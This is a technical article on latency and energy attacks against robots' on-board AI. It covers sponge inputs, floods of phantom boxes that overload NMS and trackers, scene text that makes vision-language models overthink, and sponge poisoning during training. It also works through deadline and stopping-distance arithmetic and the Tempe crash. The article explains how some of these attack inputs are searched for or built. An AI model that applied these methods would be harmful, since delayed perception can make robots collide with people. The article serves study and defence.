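# Denial-of-service and energy-latency attacks on robots that run AI on board

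## What a latency attack on a robot is

A latency attack is an input or other manipulation that makes a machine-learning model, or the software around it, take longer to answer. The answer may still be correct. These attacks are also called slowdown attacks, or energy-latency attacks because the extra computation uses electricity as well as time. On a web service, the result is a slow page or a larger bill. A moving robot can tolerate less delay because it acts on its latest picture of its surroundings, which becomes outdated while the computer works.

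### One frame through the robot

A small delivery robot on a pavement processes each camera image in several steps. Software first scales the image to the fixed size that the object detector, a neural network, requires. The detector outputs boxes around the things it has learned to recognise, each with a label and a confidence score. It usually outputs several overlapping boxes for one object, so a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. A multi-object tracker then matches the remaining boxes to objects from earlier frames, which gives each object, such as a pedestrian, a position and a speed. A planner uses this information to pick a path, and the motor controller converts the path into commands for the wheels. In some newer robots, a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images and text and answers in text, does part of this work. A vision-language-action model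 (VLA) converts camera images and an instruction directly into movement.

All of this can run on an embedded computer such as a board from NVIDIA's Jetson series, which has a modest graphics processor (GPU) and can run on battery power. Zhang, Machida and Carnevali (2026), in *Input Resolution Matters*, timed a small detector from the widely used YOLO family on a Jetson Orin NX. The neural network took about 20 milliseconds per image, the post-processing that includes NMS about 3, and the preparation of the image between 2 and 7. These stages run one after another, so a delay in any of them delays everything that follows. The end-to-end latency is the total time from the sensor reading to the output on which the next part of the robot acts.

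A data centre could do the same work faster, but the images would have to travel there and the results back. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper on attacking detectors, argues for computing at the edge because communication overhead is high and the delay may be too long for real-time use. Researchers mostly benchmark detectors on high-end GPUs with clean images, where NMS takes negligible time, but Chen and colleagues point out that its running time becomes significant on an edge device. An on-board computer also has no spare machines to absorb a surge in work. VLMs are much larger than detectors, and *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) allows for a robot whose VLM runs on board, on a nearby server or in the cloud.

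### Right answers that come late

An attack on a computer system can target its integrity or its availability. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform incorrectly and produce the predictions an adversary wants. It defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts timely and reliable access to the system's services. A sticker that makes a detector label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign violates integrity, while an attack that delays the correct label until after the robot has crossed the junction disrupts availability.

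Latency attacks target availability, so a monitor that checks only the quality of predictions may miss them, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. Often, though, the attacked system's output is wrong as well as late. In a test on a Jetson board, SlowTrack, a published attack on trackers, cut a standard tracking-accuracy score from 57.19 to 1.08.

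The term *sponge* comes from *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which describes inputs crafted to soak up energy. A sponge input can do this at an ordinary size because inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, and some models run for a variable number of steps. In the paper's text example, a language model splits a rare sixteen-letter word into four units called tokens. One typing error raises the count to seven, and a meaningless string of the same length becomes sixteen tokens. Each additional token requires more computation.

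Denial of service on a computer network usually depends on volume. The attacker sends a flood of requests, or oversized or malformed packets, until bandwidth or connection slots run out, and operators respond with rate limits, filters and spare capacity. A latency attack needs only one well-formed input that triggers disproportionate work inside the model, and that input often passes the filters. Gu and colleagues find the closest parallel in two older software attacks, both of which exploit the gap between a program's usual running time and its worst. In a hash-collision attack, the attacker submits entries that a program's lookup table stores in the same slot, so a quick lookup becomes a search through a long list. In a regular-expression attack, a short string makes a text-matching routine try an enormous number of possible matches before it fails.

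The contrast with flooding is even sharper for a robot, because its camera delivers frames at its own rate. A person in the scene cannot send more frames and can only increase the computation each frame requires.

### Measuring the slowdown

The amplification factor is the cost of the attacked input divided by the cost of a comparable ordinary one. With $C$ for the chosen cost (time, energy, tokens or boxes), the definition that Gu and colleagues give comes to

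$$F = \frac{C(a)}{\operatorname{median}\{C(b) : b \in B\}}$$

where $F$ is the amplification factor, $a$ is the attacked input and $B$ is a set of ordinary inputs $b$ matched to it. If the attacker started from a particular clean image, the cost of that image replaces the median.

A matched baseline uses the same model, settings, hardware and concurrent load as the attacked run, with a similar task and ordinary length. It must not be matched on the attacked quantity, because selecting baseline answers by the length of the attacked answer, for instance, lets the attack influence the denominator of the ratio. Repeated timings of one image measure clock noise and give little information about how other attacked images would fare. When the baseline value is zero, as with an empty scene that yields no boxes, the ratio is meaningless and only the absolute change is worth reporting.

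Han and colleagues added readable text to 3,000 road scenes and used the clean originals as the baseline. They ran each scene three times with the text and three times without it, then divided the median time with the text by the median time without it. Their strongest text made a VLM take 6.96 times as long. They measured these times on data-centre GPUs, so the ratio does not give the delay on an embedded board.

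A factor of increase also means little without the starting value. DeepSloth, an attack on networks that can stop early on easy images, raised the average latency of a system split between device and cloud to about 11 milliseconds on two image collections. Ordinary images had taken 0.5 milliseconds in one collection and 7.4 in the other, so latency rose by a factor of about 22 in the first and about 1.5 in the second. The choice of measure matters as much. Groundswell, which fills an image with phantom objects, raised the number of candidate boxes about 188-fold but the end-to-end latency on a desktop GPU only 2.7-fold. Gu and colleagues calculated both figures from the published table; the Groundswell paper's text gives more than 300-fold for the boxes.

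### The expensive step and the way in

Gu and colleagues distinguish the *bottleneck*, the step that takes a lot of time or energy to compute, from the *delivery channel*, the route by which the attacker triggers it. Accounts of these attacks often merge the two. On a robot, the bottleneck may be comparing candidate boxes, matching tracked objects, running layers that an adaptive network would normally skip, or, in a VLM, generating text before the decision.

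Seven of the thirteen perception attacks that Gu and colleagues tabulate alter the pixels of the digital image. On a robot, this requires access to the data somewhere between the camera and the model. A printed or projected pattern only has to be in the camera's view. SlowPerception used a projector and caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and in a simulator it caused collisions in 97% of runs. Han and colleagues used printed text and measured slowdowns of up to 4.74 times. None of the thirteen attacks was fully deployed on the road.

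Attackers can also slow down vehicles that share sensor data by radio. CP-Freezer, an attack from 2025, used crafted vehicle-to-vehicle messages to raise end-to-end latency more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame. It had a 100% success rate on a real-vehicle testbed.

An attacker can also act before the robot is deployed. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few model updates during training can make a network use more energy on every later input. This threat is realistic where a company outsources training or shares it among many parties. The measured energy increase was modest, up to about 1.57 times in a chip simulator. An attacker with physical access to the computer, or with software on the same machine, may also corrupt the stored model. One group flipped 31 bits in a detector's parameters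 and reported a latency increase of up to 71.6 milliseconds, or 20.4-fold.

How an attacker gets in determines which defenses can detect the attack. For example, a filter that inspects camera images cannot detect a fault in the model's weights. Ways to contain the attack depend on which step takes the extra time or energy. If flipped bits keep a language model from ever ending its answer, the surrounding software can still cut the answer off by enforcing a token limit.

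Attackers differ in knowledge too. A white-box attacker knows the model completely and can calculate which change to the input most increases latency or energy use. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the model's architecture but not its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and has to find effective inputs by experiment. Shumailov and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm, which kept and recombined the inputs that took longest to process. They also considered a blind attacker, who cannot measure anything and reuses inputs that worked elsewhere.

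NIST describes energy-latency attacks as requiring only black-box access, which fits the original sponge work better than robot perception. Chen and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the detector and concede that the assumption seems impractical. When Monteuuis and colleagues independently re-tested four attacks on NMS, the attacks did not carry over between YOLO versions or model sizes, so the attacker would have to know the exact target. The scene-text attack by Han and colleagues needs only trial runs and a way to time them, and it slowed all three VLMs they tested.

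### Three cases at the border

A crowded street naturally takes longer to process. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) traces variation in the latency of perception, planning and control, without any attacker, to changing sensor data and to the computer's own varying run time. A square full of pedestrians gives the tracker more to do and may well make the robot late. Designers have to allow for that delay, but it is not a latency attack, because the amplification factor is close to one when the baseline is another, equally full square. A crowd gathered on purpose to delay the robot is harder to classify, since the intent is hostile but the work is still in proportion to what is really there.

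An oversized file fails the test for a different reason. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about ten times as many pixels as one of 320 by 320. On the Jetson Orin NX, Zhang and colleagues found that preparing the larger image took 6.9 milliseconds, compared with 4.4 for the smaller one. The network then needed about 20 milliseconds for either, because the software first scales every image to 640 by 640. Their timings exclude loading the file, so an enormous file could add more delay before the detector starts. Even then, the extra work comes from the file's visible size, and a simple size limit stops it.

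Suppose someone crafts an image of ordinary size that triples the inference time without changing the label. This is a latency attack with a factor of three relative to the clean original, and it leaves integrity intact. A photograph that caused the same slowdown by accident would expose the same weakness without being an attack. Whether the slowdown endangers the robot depends on its deadline, the latest time at which a result is still useful to its controller. If inference takes 60 milliseconds instead of 20, the result is too late for a robot that needs one every 33 milliseconds, but the delay is harmless for a robot that can wait 100.

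The definition also leaves out attacks that freeze or halt a robot without making it do extra computation. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robot security, still counts these as attacks on availability.

### From sponge examples to robots

Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples in a paper posted in June 2020 and presented at a European security conference in 2021. To their knowledge, this was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning parts of a system. It had a large effect on language models but only a slight one on image models, so the threat to a robot's camera was limited. Later attacks on perception had more effect by targeting the steps after the neural network. Phantom Sponges and *Overload* multiplied the candidate boxes that reach NMS, and SlowTrack also overloaded the tracker. SlowPerception used a projector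 in 2024, and CP-Freezer used the radio link in 2025. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) surveyed the literature. Work in 2026 reflects changes in the models that robots run. Han and colleagues turned to VLMs, and *TrackFlood* (2026) attacks trackers that sit behind newer detectors with no NMS step. *TrackShield* (2026) presents a defence that runs inside the tracker.

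## How late is too late for a moving robot

The harm a delay causes depends on the robot's speed, its brakes and how often each part of its software needs a new result. A robot can tolerate a tenfold slowdown in one component but react too late because of a twofold slowdown in another.

### Deadlines, slack and missed frames

Slack is the time left between the end of a computation and its deadline. Negative slack means a missed deadline, and engineers call the size of the overrun tardiness. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, slightly adapted,

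$$S_i = d_i - c_i, \qquad \tau_i = \max(0,\; c_i - d_i)$$

where $S_i$ is the slack of frame $i$, $\tau_i$ its tardiness, $d_i$ its deadline and $c_i$ the moment when the computation finishes.

A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds. If the software must finish processing each image before the next one arrives, the deadline is 33 milliseconds after capture. Three frames that take 20, 30 and 40 milliseconds then have 13, 3 and −7 milliseconds of slack. Only the third is tardy, by 7 milliseconds, so the miss rate, the fraction of frames that miss their deadline, is one third.

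Gu and colleagues recommend measuring an attack's effect on the miss rate by subtracting the ordinary rate from the rate under attack. Dividing by the ordinary rate gives a huge or undefined number for a well-built system, which almost never misses a deadline in ordinary use. Subtraction also helps with systems that were late to begin with. One tracker tested in *TrackFlood* first corrects for the camera's own motion, which takes so long that the tracker missed deadlines even under very weak attacks. The paper therefore looks at how far the misses rose above that level.

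The miss rate does not show whether the misses were consecutive. Ten late frames scattered over a minute may have no visible effect, but ten in a row at 30 frames a second leave the robot without a timely result for a third of a second. Gu and colleagues therefore also ask for the longest run of consecutive misses and the time the system needs to recover after the attack stops.

A designer who wants to rule out missed deadlines needs the worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on given hardware for any permitted input. Latency attacks search for inputs that bring the running time close to this limit. Most published attacks find inputs that take a long time to process but don't prove that no other input takes longer, so their timings give only a lower bound on the worst case, and a robot that meets its deadlines under every known attack could still miss them under a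 new one.

### The distance a delay costs

A robot moving at speed $v$ covers a distance $vt$ during a delay of $t$ seconds. If it then brakes at a constant deceleration $a$, it needs $v/a$ seconds to stop and moves at half its initial speed on average, which adds $v^2/(2a)$. The total stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also describes a robot approaching a person as moving at constant speed during the reaction time, then decelerating uniformly. The table applies the formula to three machines with illustrative speeds and braking rates.

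| Machine | Speed | Deceleration | Braking distance | Added by each 0.1 s of delay | Total with 0.1 s delay | Total with 1.1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.75 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m | 2.4 m |
| Drone | 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 1.0 m | 11 m | 21 m |
| Car at 50 km/h | 13.9 m/s | 7 m/s² | 13.8 m | 1.4 m | 15.2 m | 29.1 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but the distance travelled during a delay grows only in proportion to speed. Delay therefore makes up a larger share of a slow machine's stopping distance. A delay of $t = v/(2a)$ doubles the stopping distance. That is half a second for this warehouse robot and about one second for the drone and the car.

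Rearranging the formula gives the longest delay that a robot can afford when an obstacle is a distance $d$ ahead:

$$t_{\max} = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

The warehouse robot can react up to 0.83 seconds late and still stop before reaching a person 2 metres away. The car can react up to 0.45 seconds late for an obstacle at 20 metres. Both limits are more than ten times the 33-millisecond frame deadline, so a single missed frame usually only lengthens the stopping distance. A robot that detects its own delay can also compensate by driving more slowly. With a delay of 1.1 seconds, the warehouse robot can still stop within 2 metres if it keeps below 1.3 metres a second.

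The delay in these formulas is the full reaction time, which can be twice the inference time. If the software takes $L$ seconds to process each image and fetches a new one only when it has finished, a person who steps out just after a fetch will not appear until the next image, up to $L$ seconds later. The software then needs another $L$ seconds to process that image. When inference takes the usual 20 milliseconds, the difference is negligible. If an attack stretches inference to half a second, the car may travel 14 metres before it starts to brake.

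### Reaction time in the safety standards

Industrial safety standards use similar arithmetic and add the movement of the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies ISO 13855, the standard that determines how far a light curtain must stand from a dangerous machine:

$$S = K \cdot T + C$$

Here $S$ is the minimum distance and $T$ is the total time from detection to standstill. The standard sets the approach speed $K$ at 1.6 metres a second for a walking person and 2 metres a second for a reaching hand or arm. $C$ allows for how far a body part can pass through the curtain before triggering it. Each extra 100 milliseconds in $T$ therefore adds 16 centimetres to the minimum distance for a walking person.

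$T$ is hard to establish for a humanoid because its stopping time depends on its balance software and on where it is in its stride. The paper uses the longest measured stopping time and does not call the resulting distance certified. The robot may also walk towards the curtain, which adds its speed to the person's.

Robots that share a space with people can use speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before a person comes closer than a protective separation distance. The formulas for this distance first appeared in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. As *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, moved them into Annex L, a binding part of its text. With constant speeds, the distance is

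$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + C + z_r + z_s$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the human and the robot, $t_r$ is the reaction time, $t_s$ the stopping time and $b$ the braking distance. $C$ is again an intrusion allowance, and $z_r$ and $z_s$ cover uncertainty about the positions of the robot and the person. The reaction time appears twice because both parties keep moving while the system reacts. Each extra second of it adds $v_h + v_r$ to the distance. If the two approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres a second, for example, 60 milliseconds more reaction time adds 0.156 metres.

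*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that recalculates its protective distance every 0.1 seconds. Its software surrounds each link of the arm with a sphere that grows as the arm speeds up, and the arm stops when a person enters one. These stops made production take 11% longer than without safety intervention. A longer reaction time enlarges the spheres, so a delay can reduce output even if it endangers nobody.

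The calculation protects people only if $t_r$ covers the actual delay. An attack that slows a neural network in the protective chain could push the delay past $t_r$, and the robot would then keep too short a distance. Many industrial installations avoid this by giving the protective function its own sensors and safety controller, which a slow neural network does not delay. The humanoid study uses a light curtain and a controller of this kind, and engineers can assess both with established methods, but the robot's own reaction has no comparable certification.

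### How often each layer needs a result

A robot's software works in layers that run at very different rates. Motor control is the fastest: the research interface of Franka's robot arms expects a new command every millisecond. Perception follows the camera, and *TrackFlood* uses the 33-millisecond deadline of a 30-frame-a-second stream. For cars, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, take about 0.1 seconds as the usual perception interval. (They are a different group from the one behind *Overload*.)

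Models that process language are slower. The largest version of RT-2, a VLA that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, produced one to three actions a second and ran in the cloud. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, combined a slow and a fast model on board in its 2025 Helix system. According to the company, a VLM interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller network turns the VLM's output into movement 200 times a second.

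In such a design, the motors keep running when the VLM is late, because the fast network continues with the last guidance it received. It normally issues about 25 commands on each piece of guidance. The strongest text attack by Han and colleagues made a VLM take about seven times as long on data-centre GPUs. If the same factor applied to a VLM that answers every 125 milliseconds, the gap between answers would grow to nearly 0.9 seconds, and the fast network would issue about 175 commands on the same guidance. It could still react to its own camera input, but its goal would be out of date.

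### Working from a stock of actions

Many VLAs cope with slow inference by producing several actions at once, called an action chunk. If a policy, the model that chooses the robot's actions, outputs $H$ actions and the robot executes $r$ of them per second, the chunk lasts $H/r$ seconds. At 50 actions per second, a chunk of 50 actions lasts one second. If the robot starts computing the next chunk as it begins executing this one, it runs out of actions only if the computation takes more than a second.

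The simplest robot executes a chunk, stands still while the model computes the next one, and continues. Asynchronous execution removes the pause by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. This has a cost, because the new chunk starts from an observation made before the computation began. If inference takes $L$ seconds, the first $rL$ actions of the chunk are out of date when it arrives, and the robot has to skip them. It then has $H/r - L$ seconds of movement left, and the next inference must finish within that time. For a robot that computes one chunk after another, a sustained delay is therefore tolerable only if

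$$L \le \frac{H}{2r}$$

A full chunk of 50 actions, executed at 50 per second, lasts one second. A single slow answer can use up that whole second, but if every answer is slow, the robot runs out of actions once the delay reaches half a second.

A robot arm can also jerk when it switches between chunks, for example if the old chunk was taking it around the left of a cup and the new one goes around the right. Black, Galliker and Levine addressed this in 2025 in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. Their method, real-time chunking, fixes the actions that the robot will execute while the model is still computing and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them. It works without retraining on existing policies that generate actions by gradually refining noise. They tested it on twelve simulated tasks and on six real tasks with two-armed robots. On the real robots, added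 delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds did not reduce its performance, but they slowed a robot that paused for every inference.

These delays were steady and were not caused by attacks. Real-time chunking uses recent inference times to estimate in advance how many actions to fix. If an input suddenly made inference much longer, inference could still be running when the fixed actions ended, and the new chunk would no longer join up with the movement. A longer chunk gives more time for inference but makes the robot slower to respond, because the actions in it cannot reflect anything that happened after the observation. If a person reaches into the workspace halfway through a one-second chunk, the policy may not respond until the next chunk arrives.

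### From a slow stage to a late robot

Most published attacks report how much they slow one stage. To find the effect on the whole pipeline, Gu and colleagues start from an ordinary end-to-end latency $T$, of which the attacked stage takes a share $f$. The stage normally needs $fT$ and everything else $(1-f)T$. If the attack slows the stage $A$ times, the new total is

$$AfT + (1-f)T = T\,[1 + f(A-1)]$$

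The pipeline slows by the factor in square brackets. It misses a deadline $D$ only if the new total exceeds $D$, which requires

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

A pipeline with $T = 20$ and $D = 33$ milliseconds has 13 milliseconds of slack. A stage that takes a tenth of the total time normally runs for 2 milliseconds and can grow to 15 before the robot misses a deadline, so the slowdown factor $A$ must exceed 7.5. A stage that takes half the time runs for 10 milliseconds and can grow to 23, so a factor just above 2.3 is enough. An attack that makes the first stage five times slower therefore leaves the pipeline on time at 28 milliseconds, while one that makes the second stage only three times slower makes it late at 40.

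This is the same relation as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program speeds up when one part becomes faster. It explains why an attack can slow one stage by a much larger factor than the whole pipeline. SlowTrack slowed tracking about 454-fold but the whole perception pipeline about 28-fold, which is consistent with tracking normally taking about 6% of the pipeline's time.

Theslowdown an attack can cause is also limited, because a detector passes on a limited number of boxes and a language model stops at its configured answer length. If the largest possible slowdown is below the threshold, no refinement of the attack can cause a missed deadline. *TrackFlood* reports results on both sides of the threshold on a Jetson AGX Orin. When the attack could change each pixel only up to a standard limit, pipelines using the ByteTrack tracker became 1.09 to 1.47 times slower and missed no 33-millisecond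 deadlines. When it could change each pixel by up to four times as much, one of these pipelines became 6.9 times slower and missed 62% of its deadlines.

*TrackFlood* calculates these totals by adding the detector's GPU time to the tracker's CPU time. It leaves out the time spent preparing images and decoding the detector's output, so the true slack is smaller. Zhang and colleagues measured 2 to 7 milliseconds for image preparation alone, though on a smaller Jetson board. A pipeline that takes 30 milliseconds by *TrackFlood*'s count could therefore already be late.

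### When stages overlap

The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that slowing one leaves the others unchanged. Neither assumption holds for every robot. If a camera branch takes 20 milliseconds and a laser-scanner branch running beside it takes 12, an attack can add 8 milliseconds to the scanner branch without delaying the stage that combines their outputs. Stages that share a GPU can also slow each other, so an attack on one may delay another.

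Pipelining lets the detector start on the next image while the tracker is still working on the previous one. The robot can then process more frames per second, because only the slowest stage limits the rate. But each frame still has to pass through every stage, so the results are no fresher. With a 12-millisecond detector and an 8-millisecond tracker, a pipelined system could deliver a result every 12 milliseconds, each describing the scene as it was 20 milliseconds earlier.

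An attack becomes much more serious when one stage takes longer than the interval between frames. Suppose an attacked tracker needs 50 milliseconds per frame while new frames arrive every 33 milliseconds. If the software processes every frame in order, each one waits about 17 milliseconds longer than the one before. After 60 frames, or two seconds of video, the tracker is about a second behind, and it needs time to clear the backlog after the attack ends. Software that discards old frames and always takes the newest avoids this growing delay, but it processes fewer frames and may lose track of fast-moving objects.

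### A simulated car three seconds behind

Chen and colleagues simulated how a perception delay affects a car's driving. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, for the camera images and a second simulator for the other traffic. They wrote the perception, prediction and control software themselves on ROS, a common framework for robot software. Their detector, Pix2Seq, outputs bounding boxes as a sequence of tokens and stops when it produces an end token. The attack makes that token unlikely, so the detector keeps generating more. The attacker knows the model completely and places a pattern at the roadside or on the car's camera.

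The attack raised inference time from between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds to about 3.2 seconds. In a 40-second drive, the detector could therefore complete only 12 or 13 inferences instead of about 400. The attacked car crashed in all 40 runs of a car-following test, while the researchers observed no collisions in ordinary driving. In a second test, it drove through a red light because its software had not yet processed the signal change.

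The control software tried to compensate for old data by estimating the other vehicle's current position, assuming that it had kept a constant speed. However, the researchers note that such controllers commonly look about 2 seconds ahead, and the delay was longer. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 44 metres in 3.2 seconds, almost three times the stopping distance in the table for a 0.1-second delay. A delay that long could plausibly cause a crash by itself.

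The experiment cannot confirm this, because the attack also falsified the detections. Runs in which correct detections arrived 3.2 seconds late would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports none. Gu and colleagues describe the study as an analysis of full autonomous vehicle stacks, but it covers one stack built by the researchers and one simulated map. The paper also mentions no automatic stop for overdue results, which might have prevented some of the collisions by stopping the vehicle.

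### One second in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what a deliberate one-second delay can mean on the road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. No attacker was involved. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact.

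Uber had programmed the car to wait one second when it detected an emergency, a delay the company called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car did not warn the operator when the delay began.

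The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, at 43.2 miles an hour (about 70 km/h). Action suppression ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, at 40.5 miles an hour. At the recorded speeds, the car travelled about 19 metres in that second. It was slowing slightly, but only for a turn it had planned earlier.

By the time the wait began, emergency braking within Uber's limits could no longer have prevented the collision. Uber capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than it had left. Uber also designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften an unavoidable crash.

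A faster response with fewer restrictions might have changed the outcome. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and Volvo simulated how that braking would have reacted. In the simulation, the car braked 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

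The car had already lost 4.4 seconds to wrong classifications and predictions before the deliberate one-second wait began. Its radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, and it did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

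## Inputs that remove a network's savings in time and energy

Many neural networks do less work on an ordinary input than their size suggests. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, and some networks stop early, or ignore parts of an image, when the answer seems clear. These savings depend on the input, so an attacker can craft an input that removes them. The network then does all the work it was built for, but no more, which puts a ceiling on the amplification factor:

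$$F_{\max} = \frac{W_{\text{full}}}{W_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

An attack can increase a network's work by at most a factor of $W_{\text{full}}/W_{\text{ordinary}}$, where $W_{\text{full}}$ is the work without any savings and $W_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the work on a typical input. If a network normally does two thirds of its full work, the limit is 1.5 times its ordinary work. A designer can calculate this limit before the robot leaves the factory.

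### Zeros save energy only on hardware that skips them

A layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training and adds up the products. Many image networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results are the layer's activations. Their sparsity is the share that are zero, and their density is the share that are nonzero.

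A product with zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip can skip it. Cinà and colleagues cite a hardware study in which 44% of a network's operations, on average, were additions or multiplications with zero. A chip designed to skip them raised throughput by a factor of 1.37 and halved energy use.

Gu and colleagues point out that the standard routines for dense computation on ordinary GPUs generally multiply zeros like any other number. NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU, can speed up a network in which two of every four weights are zero, but a camera image cannot change the weights, which are fixed after training. On a robot that runs its detector with dense GPU routines, an image that produces fewer zeros should therefore take about as long as any other. The attack needs a chip or software library that skips zero activations, such as a processor in Samsung's flagship phones.

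The network must also produce zeros before the attack. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) replaced ReLU with a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, and energy use rose close to its maximum without any attack. Many recent YOLO detectors use SiLU, a smooth function that almost never outputs an exact zero, so they have little sparsity for an attacker to remove.

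### Searching for expensive inputs

Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge inputs in two ways, one of which was a genetic search. It starts from random images, and in each round it keeps the highest-scoring ones, recombines them and adds noise. An image scores higher if it produces fewer zeros inside the model. If the attacker cannot see inside the model, the search scores images by how much time or energy they take to process.

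The other search requires full access to the model. It calculates how each pixel affects the activations and adjusts the pixels to minimise

$$-\sum_{l} \lVert a_l \rVert_2$$

where $a_l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ and $\lVert a_l \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Making this expression small makes the activations large.

Cinà and colleagues object that a layer's activations can have a larger norm even when fewer of them are nonzero. In a layer with four activations, the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a norm of 4, while 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a norm of only 2. The search would rank the first set higher, although the second would give a zero-skipping chip four times as much work.

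Shumailov and colleagues raised the energy use and latency of language models roughly 30-fold when they could inspect the model, according to Raptis and Stratigopoulos's *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026). In a test against a commercial translation service, whose model they could not inspect, one sponge input raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. That 6,000-fold increase covers the whole remote service, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect on a model running on an embedded board. The ceiling for a network with a fixed amount of work also does not apply to language models, because their work grows with the number of tokens.

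According to te Lintelo and colleagues, the original sponge images raised the energy use of image networks by 3% at most. They left these images out of their own comparison because the complete code is not public and they could not reproduce the published results.

### Plain images do about as well

Müller and Quiring (2024) later re-implemented both searches more successfully in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, obtaining activation densities close to the original ones on seven image classifiers. They measured density after ReLU, not energy, so their work supports the mechanism but does not establish how much electricity it uses.

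They also noticed that the crafted images consisted mostly of evenly coloured areas. They then generated nearly uniform images directly, with only a little random variation between pixels. The table shows the average density for four of the seven networks, as a percentage of activations.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Genetic search | Gradient search | Nearly uniform images | 100 densest photographs |
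|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 55.5 |
| DenseNet-201 | 47.8 | 55.1 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 51.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 65.1 | 68.4 | 66.9 |

The searches took 23 to 136 minutes per image, depending on the method and network, whereas a nearly uniform image takes almost no time to make.

The explanation lies in the steps before ReLU. A convolution, the basic operation of these networks, slides small filters over the image, and each filter responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge. A flat area contains no pattern, so the responses stay close to zero. The network then rescales each filter's responses with fixed numbers from training, a step called batch normalisation. With a positive scaling factor $\gamma$, a response comes out positive if it exceeds

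$$\theta = \mu - \frac{\beta s}{\gamma}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation recorded during training and $\beta$ is a learned offset. Müller and Quiring found that this threshold is more often negative than positive in common networks. Suppose it is −0.2. A flat area with responses of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 passes all three through ReLU. A detailed area with responses of −3, 0 and 3 loses one of them. The flat area therefore leaves fewer zeros.

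Ordinary scenes can also produce dense activations, such as a clear sky in view of a drone's camera or a blank wall in front of a warehouse robot. In the tests, the densest real photographs came within about four percentage points of the crafted images in activation density. A power budget that covers flat scenes therefore covers most of the increase these attacks cause.

The uniform images also worked on networks other than the one they were tuned for, so an attacker would not need access to the robot's model. Better attacks may exist, but Müller and Quiring think they would be hard to find because an input has less control over deeper layers and no single image can match all the filters in the first layers. Phantom Sponges attacks the NMS step of a YOLO detector because an earlier attempt to reduce sparsity inside the detector failed.

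### Building the extra work into the model

In sponge poisoning, which makes ordinary images expensive by interfering with training, the attacker adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(w) - \lambda E(w)$$

$L$ measures the network's errors, $w$ is its weights, and $E$ estimates the number of nonzero activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives more importance to wasting energy. To avoid the problem with the norm, Cinà and colleagues estimate the count directly by summing $a^2/(a^2+\sigma)$ over all activations $a$. With a very small $\sigma$, this fraction is close to 1 for any activation clearly different from zero, whatever its size.

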